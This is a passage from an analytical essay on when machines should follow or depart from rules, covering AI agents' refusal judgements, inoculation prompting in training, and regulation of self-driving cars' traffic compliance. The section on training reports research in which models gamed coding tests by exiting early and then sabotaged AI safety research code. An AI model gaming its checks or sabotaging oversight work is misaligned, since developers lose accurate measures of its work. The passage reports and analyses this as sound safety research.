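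The gap is a slightly misleading measure. If 60 percent of people would deliver the pizza and a model always delivers it, the model agrees with the majority but has a gap of 40 points. A model can also get a fairly small gap without any judgement. If people's refusal rates were spread evenly between 8 and 91 percent, roughly the range in the first table, a model that refused at random half the time would miss them by about 21 points on average. GPT-4o's gap on new scenarios was 23.6 points, which is no better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the trained models had merely become more lenient, and found that their refusals followed the severity of the departure much as people's did. So the models had learned something about degree, but they still fell some way short of human judgement.

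The newest models in the experiment, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Newer generations have replaced them and could have quite different refusal rates. The test would be easy to repeat on the newer models because the scenarios are public.

The majority's answer is also probably not always right. The friend with the flour would almost certainly forgive the extra cent, and someone running a red light to reach a person who has fainted might be able to plead necessity. But a welfare officer who pays a family above the income limit is spending public money without permission, even if the motive is kind. Someone who disagrees with the limit should ask the legislature to raise it. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people.

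This matters more for software because software applies rules consistently. Applicants cannot count on an exception for the family if one officer in five would refuse it, but if an agent handles every application and always allows one extra dollar, the limit has in effect gone up by a dollar. Transport Systems Catapult predicted the same effect for speeding tolerances.

The experiment also left out the option of asking the friend, which a sensible assistant would often do. A software agent can send a message from the shop with almost no effort. This resembles the German technical supervisor approving a manoeuvre, but it works better here because the purchase can wait a minute. An agent that asked about every cent would soon become tiresome, so the friend, who has the authority to change the rule, might revise it slightly by replying that "anything up to $11 is fine".

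### Permission during training

Training can also accidentally teach a language model to break rules. During training, a program often scores the model's work, for example by running tests on code the model writes. If the model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the task, it still gets the reward, even though it was instructed to write working code.

A model trained to break a rule in one area can then misbehave in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which gave the assistant permission to write equally flawed code.

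Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or even requests the shortcut, and they remove it when they use the model. The model learns from the same examples, but taking the shortcut no longer violates its instructions.

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about shortcuts and then trained it on real coding tasks that the company knew were open to cheating. The model could, for instance, make a program exit early so that the tests counted as passed. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere. In 12 percent of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant for research on AI safety. One line in the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases.

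*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a mathematical explanation. In a simplified version, a model cheats on 5 percent of tasks and the scoring pushes it towards 100 percent, so training has to add 95 percentage points of cheating. If an instruction to cheat already raises the rate to 90 percent, training has only 10 points left to add, and there is less new behaviour to carry over into ordinary use. The theory predicts that instructions which elicit more cheating before training will protect better, and the experiments support this. Developers can therefore compare many instructions before training and keep the one that elicits the most cheating, instead of doing a training run for each.

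The protection is incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Tan and colleagues, which shares its main title with the first team's paper, trained models on insecure code under an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. Without that instruction, the models behaved well. But telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code", which a user might type with good intentions, could bring it back.

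The method also depends on finding an instruction that works. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, perhaps because the untrained models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and did best with one asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". For some traits, hardly any instruction worked. This problem will probably get worse as models get better at refusing. The researchers propose replacing the instructions with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model.

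Inoculation loosely resembles the stop-as-yield laws, which did not noticeably increase reckless riding, as far as the patchy records show. But permitting a breach doesn't prevent the harm that the breach itself causes. A program that exits before the tests run still doesn't work, even if the model was allowed to write it.

When developers know about a flaw in the scoring, they should fix it, because that removes both the cheating and what the model would learn from it. Inoculation, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is permitted, is more useful against flaws they have not found yet. A model's good behaviour elsewhere does not show that the permitted shortcut is safe.

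### Keeping rules that seem pointless

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) defines "silly rules" as rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code. It argues that these rules are useful because they show people whether a group enforces its rules at all. Most arguments for changing a rule assume instead that a pointless rule has no value.

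Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that a group punishes 80 percent of breaches or only 20 percent. Each punishment the newcomer sees multiplies the odds in favour of the first possibility by four, so three in a row give odds of 64 to 1. If people break the one important rule once a month, seeing three punishments takes at least three months. If they also break each of nine silly rules once a month, it can take about nine days, and most of the breaches do no harm.

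Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups whose members stay only if they expect others to enforce the rules. Silly rules made these groups more robust when something reduced members' confidence in enforcement. The groups also adapted better, because members found out sooner when too few others were willing to enforce rules. These benefits depend on the silly rules placing little burden on members.

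Köster and colleagues (2022) found a related effect among artificial agents that learned by trial and error. The agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose harm came so late that they struggled to connect it with the berry. The group learned to avoid that berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish offenders. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the group's total reward further, even though it put good food off limits. The extra taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they learned to comply only after others had learned to punish.

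This is a reason not to remove every rule that looks useless, but it applies less well to machines than to people. A fleet of cars programmed to stop at every sign needs no practice. The simulated agents also started with no norms, whereas drivers and courts already have plenty of practice at enforcing rules. A rule that delays millions of drivers by a few seconds a day also adds up to a lot of lost time.

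An agent that does not buy the flour because of a spending limit has been unhelpful, but its owner has learned that it respects such a limit, with much less money at risk than $10,000. The experiments on insecure code and cheating give some reason to think that language models that commit small breaches are also more likely to commit large ones. However, an agent could learn to obey only the trivial limits that its owner is likely to check. Obedience to a small limit is better evidence when the owner cannot predict which limit will matter, and when the agent keeps a record of the purchases it turned down.

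## Procedures for revising rules and machines together

Co-design means revising rules and machines together and testing each against the other. Otherwise, lawmakers can change a rule without knowing how machines will respond, and companies can change a machine without asking whether the rule still makes sense. For instance, a legislature might let robotaxis yield instead of stopping at some stop signs, but only after seeing how often their software misses pedestrians. Britain has one of the more detailed plans for running this process.

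### Britain's test for lawful driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport minister to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions. The Act defines "legally" as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". An infraction is anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the government expects the full framework in the second half of 2027.

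Parliament therefore did not demand perfect compliance, but the word "risk" fits errors better than planned violations. A car that misreads a faded sign once in a million miles has a low risk of committing an infraction, while one programmed to roll through empty junctions will commit an infraction at the first empty junction it reaches. The definition allows for mistakes and perhaps for rare emergencies, but hardly for habitual violations.

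The Act does not define "acceptably low" numerically. At one infraction per 100,000 miles, for example, a fleet that drives a million miles a day would commit ten a day. After any of them, the minister could suspend the authorisation, order the company to prevent similar breaches, fine it, or do nothing, so the standard in practice will depend on how officials use these powers. This is another enforcement tolerance, although here the regulator can demand the company's records.

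The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended in 2022 that penalties for traffic violations by self-driving vehicles should not be automatic. A company would not get the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction. The regulator would first find out how and why it happened. This is a good start for revising rules and machines together, because the cause might be bad software or a badly designed junction.

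Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe the general difficulty of giving companies legal certainty without overregulating them. They mention concrete metrics as one option. A single limit on the number of infractions would be a poor metric, because ten harmless stops in box junctions would count as worse than running one red light. Separate limits for each kind of rule would work better.

The minister who authorises a self-driving car does not control all the rules it must follow. According to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the safety principles are a "reserved matter", so UK ministers set them for Scotland and Wales too. But the Welsh government lowered the default speed limit in built-up areas to 20 mph in 2023, and councils set many local restrictions. The Act lets the minister amend how existing traffic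 laws apply to a person in the driving seat while the car drives itself, but this power does not cover what the car may do.

The Law Commissions recommended a forum where developers, regulators and road users would discuss how to adapt road rules for automated driving. The forum could only make recommendations to the governments and councils responsible for the rules. That seems right, since a forum with many developers should not write traffic law, but its advice would carry more weight if the governments had to reply by a deadline. Companies would also have to keep up with any changes. The Act's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), suggest requiring a self-driving feature to stay lawful even if traffic laws change.

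### Ten draft principles

In June 2026 the government published a draft of ten safety principles for judging whether a vehicle drives safely. The first is that these vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Obeying the rules is therefore part of driving safely as well as part of the Act's definition of "legally".

The Highway Code contains legal duties, marked "must", and advice, marked "should". A human driver who ignores the advice has not necessarily broken any law, though a court may take it into account. The draft does not distinguish between the two, so officials could hold machines to advice that people may lawfully ignore.

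The tenth principle covers comparisons with human drivers and data derived from them. Such data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". So if only a fifth of drivers stop completely at a stop sign, a company could not cite the other four-fifths as examples of careful driving to justify programming its vehicles not to stop completely.

Discarding every journey that contains a violation could throw away most of the good driving. If a good driver has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of 20 rules that come up on a journey, only about 36 percent of journeys (0.95²⁰) would be free of violations. Filtering by manoeuvre would keep more of the good driving, but developers would still lose examples of people who broke a rule for a good reason, such as swerving across a solid line to avoid a child, unless somebody labelled those examples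 separately.

The government had received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. According to its summary, respondents disagreed about whether matching "careful and competent" human drivers was ambitious enough. Some thought this standard was too low for machines that don't get tired, and others thought a higher one would delay the benefits. Of the 56 who answered a question about the government's account of careful automated driving, 27 percent agreed with all of it, 46 percent with most of it and 13 percent with little or none.

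Several respondents said that obeying all traffic laws was a mark of careful driving, but none of the 39 questions asked when a vehicle should break one. Many respondents suggested monitoring near misses and breaches of traffic rules, though some industry respondents objected that near misses are of little practical use for judging these systems. A count of breaches should at least record the reason for each, so that a justified swerve is not mistaken for a fault.

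The consultation on the draft safety principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, an industry group, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wanted clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The government appears not to have responded by early December. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so correcting the principles should be easier than adopting them.

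### Whether the draft allows justified exceptions

The first principle contains no exception for emergencies, but the third calls for "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm" and the eighth for responding to instructions from emergency services. The draft does not rank the principles, so it leaves open what a car should do when obeying the law would hurt somebody.

The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, which allows some weighing of one against another. An official seems very unlikely to refuse to authorise a car because it swerves around children. But a developer who has to program the order of priority in advance needs more guidance than that.

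The Act may help, because a vehicle commits an infraction only if a human driver would have committed an offence. If the human would have had a complete defence, there is arguably no infraction. But the Act requires officials to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, and the exception for driving on a footpath in an emergency depends on the driver's purpose, such as saving a life. Read literally, the assumption could deny a car a defence that a person would have. A court might well read it more generously, but settling the point beforehand would be better.

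Adding one sentence to the first principle would probably be enough. It could let a vehicle depart from a traffic rule when an authorised official directs it to, or when this is necessary to prevent greater harm and the vehicle detects that its path is clear. This exception would still not allow a vehicle to roll through an empty junction.

Regulators would also need records to check such claims. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, lists events that cars will probably have to log, including the start and end of every emergency manoeuvre, any collision, and any time a human brakes or steers while the car is driving itself. These records would help regulators check claims about emergency swerves, but a rolling stop that hurt nobody would not match anything on the list.

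### Other ways to hold machines to the rules

In the United States, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and the tests to measure them. The agency will seek comments first and hopes to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in a Bloomberg interview reprinted by Claims Journal that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

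A fixed test offers a certainty that Britain's "acceptably low risk" standard does not, but it covers only the situations on its list, and manufacturers can tune a product to pass it. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test. Varying the test situations at random would make such tuning harder.

American states write their own traffic laws, so a federal test at a stop sign should check whether the car follows the law of the state it is in. Otherwise, whenever a state changed its law, NHTSA would have to rewrite the test, or cars would still be tested against the old law.

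The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems relies more on the manufacturer's own processes. As the British government describes it, a company must run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human. As of June 2026, the regulation had not yet been adopted, and Britain expected it to take effect in early 2027 if it was.

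A safety case can deal with situations that no test designer thought of. However, the company writes it, and some respondents to the British call for evidence objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. Other respondents wanted Britain to add nothing to the UN requirements, but it should add requirements on traffic rules, which differ between countries and which the UN regulation does not harmonise.

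China has focused on who is responsible for a violation. Its legislature began reviewing a draft amendment to the national traffic law on August 25, 2026. Under the draft, the producer or importer would be responsible if a car breaks a rule while driving itself, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that a company that blames something other than the self-driving function would have to supply evidence.

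Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because the company holds the data. But Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the draft, warned Sixth Tone that carmakers could switch the system off or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability. He wants clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how to prevent tampering. The draft would also give companies a strong reason to obey every rule, including pointless ones, so the government would still need a way to identify the pointless ones.

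California's notices of noncompliance could supply that information. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send a notice to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit.

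If cars from several companies receive notices at the same junction, the state should inspect the junction. If one company's cars receive them all over the city, the software is the more likely cause. To make this comparison, the department would have to publish the rule, place and company for each notice, along with each company's mileage, because the raw total would mostly reflect where police officers were.

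### Exemptions, trials and official code

A time-limited exemption lets a company depart from a rule for a few years in return for reports. The American exemption for warning beacons on driverless trucks works this way. The main danger is that regulators will renew an exemption because nothing terrible happened, even though the fleet was too small to show whether the departure was safe.

NHTSA has long had the power to exempt vehicles from equipment standards, but each exemption has been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, normally for two years. If 2,500 cars each drove 20,000 miles a year for two years, they would cover 100 million miles, over which ordinary American traffic kills slightly more than one person. If the exempt cars killed no one over that distance, the 3/*n* rule of thumb would rule out only a rate above three deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the ordinary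 rate. Companies should therefore also have to report more frequent events, such as hard braking near pedestrians.

Britain is also planning a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services. The Department for Transport wants it to be flexible and to avoid the difficulties of applying existing legislation. A separate scheme is quicker than rewriting taxi law, but it leaves human taxi drivers under the old rules. If a rule turns out to be unnecessary for both automated services and human drivers, the government should remove it for both.

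A sunset clause makes a new rule expire unless legislators renew it. Delaware's stop-as-yield law had one, and legislators renewed the law on crash figures that chance could largely explain. Renewal is even more likely when companies have built a service around what the rule permits. Legislators can reduce the risk of renewing a rule on weak evidence by stating before the trial what they will measure, how much data they need and which results would end the rule.

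Governments can also publish traffic rules in a form that software can read. The British Act lets ministers require councils to supply details of local traffic restrictions, so that a car could download a new speed limit instead of recognising the sign. A full machine-readable traffic code would spare each company from translating the rules itself, which would be valuable given how differently 52 programmers interpreted a single speed limit.

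Somebody must decide what "near" or "reasonable" means when traffic law is officially translated into code, and few legislators could read the file containing those decisions. An error in the file would also reach every company's fleet at once. Three safeguards seem necessary. The printed law should prevail when the two versions conflict. The government should publish worked examples with the code, such as a parked van beside a solid line, so that people who can't program can check the results. And a company that follows the official code in good faith should not pay a penalty for errors in it, provided the company installs the correction promptly. Temporary signs and police directions would still have to override the code.

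### Breaking the rule first

All these procedures assume that a company asks before it acts. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) examines companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Some launch in a legal grey area or in open breach of the law, grow quickly, and then ask their customers to lobby for them. By the time legislators respond, the service may be too popular to ban. Uber and Airbnb are the best-known examples.

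Uber tried something similar with automated cars. In December 2016 it put them on San Francisco's streets without the state's testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a human was supervising. About a week later, California revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Tesla's rolling stop was a milder case, since it changed one behaviour rather than a whole business.

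The usual defence, which has some merit, is that some rules change only under pressure. Established businesses often defend rules that protect them from competition, and regulators have little reason to hurry because they get blamed for crashes but seldom for delays. Idaho adopted its stop-as-yield law partly because so many cyclists broke the old rule that their cases burdened the courts.

But companies can press for a rule change without breaking the law. Aurora got its waiver from the warning-triangle rule by applying and then suing, without running driverless trucks in breach of the rule. Idaho's cyclists did break the law, but they mainly endangered themselves, whereas a robotaxi company that breaks a traffic rule to make a point endangers people who never agreed to take part.

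Companies would have less excuse for acting without permission if regulators promised a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time. When a company breaks a rule anyway, the fine should at least remove the profit it made by doing so. Ignoring the safety data it gathered would be wasteful, but the company should not get permanent permission just because it already has customers. Withdrawing a programmed behaviour is much easier than closing a taxi service. Tesla, for example, removed the rolling stop with a software update.

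DAC Beachcroft, the law firm that once warned about gridlock, recommended in its response to the British call for evidence that regulation should start from safety, even at significant cost. The firm argued that the government could then use data from the first vehicles to re-examine the requirements safely, whereas tightening them after incidents would damage public confidence. This is a sensible default, but cars that always stop produce no crash data on rolling stops, so regulators who start strict need another way to test a looser rule.

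### A decision procedure, tried on a rolling stop

Suppose a company asks a state to let its robotaxis roll slowly through all-way stops when nobody else is there. The questions below start with those that cost the least to answer, so that a weak proposal fails before anyone pays for a trial.

| Question | Data needed | Answer for the rolling stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may change the rule? | The text of the law and the exact conditions proposed | The state legislature |
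| Does the hazard remain when no human drives? | Crashes at all-way stops, by type and victim | Yes, the car may hit somebody it has not detected |
| Would a change to the car or the road do as well? | Seconds lost to the stop itself and to hesitation afterwards | Possibly |
| Who bears the added risk? | Pedestrians and cyclists per junction, and the share of robotaxis carrying passengers | Mostly people outside the car |
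| How often does the machine misjudge? | Occupied junctions that the software took for empty | Unknown |
| Can other people predict it? | How pedestrians react to a car that slows but does not stop | Unknown |
| Does a limited trial confirm the estimates? | Hard braking, near misses and injuries, with a comparison group | Too early |
| Should the change be permanent, and for whom? | The trial results, and the same measures for attentive human drivers | Too early |

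The company may be able to save much of the time without any legal change. If its cars stop for one second and then hesitate for three, it should fix the hesitation. The city could also replace stop signs with yield signs where the view is clear, which would help human drivers too.

Because people outside the car bear most of the risk, a good overall crash record is not enough. Koopman and Widen, in a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria, including lowering total risk and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The legislature should therefore ask for separate detection rates for children, wheelchair users and cyclists, and reject the proposal if any group would be clearly worse off.

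The company can estimate its error rate without breaking the law. Its cars would keep making full stops while the software recorded, at each junction, whether it would have rolled through. But a car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, so somebody has to check its logs against footage from independent cameras.

If the state put cameras at 200 junctions and robotaxis passed each one 100 times a day, the cameras would record 3 million passes in 150 days. If the software never mistook an occupied junction for an empty one in those passes, the risk of that mistake would probably be below one in a million per pass. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day makes about 110 million passes a year, so it could still overlook somebody about 110 times in that year. Most of those people would probably escape injury, but the company would have to show that.

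The same cameras would need about four years to get the limit down to one in 10 million. The cars can speed this up. Each car has more time to detect people once it stops at the line, so the company can compare what the software detected on approach with what it detected while stationary. The fleet would produce 30 million such comparisons in 100 days. These would reveal people the software detected late but not those it never detected, so the company would still need the cameras.

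Recordings of cars that always stop cannot show how pedestrians would react to one that keeps rolling. The company could test this on a closed course with volunteers, including blind people, before any trial on public roads.

There are no published data on misjudgement, so the proposal should stop there for now. The legislature could require full stops and invite the company to start recording such data. If the results were good, a trial could follow at junctions chosen at random from a list of suitable ones, with the rest used for comparison. Permission to roll through should expire on a fixed date, and the state should be able to suspend it within a day, because a faulty update would affect every car. Each new software release would have to pass the detection test again before cars running it could roll through a junction.

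If the trial went well, the legislature would still have to choose between an exception for robotaxis and a new rule for everyone. It should measure how well attentive human drivers do at the same junctions under the same conditions. If those drivers do as well as the robotaxis, the city can put up yield signs.
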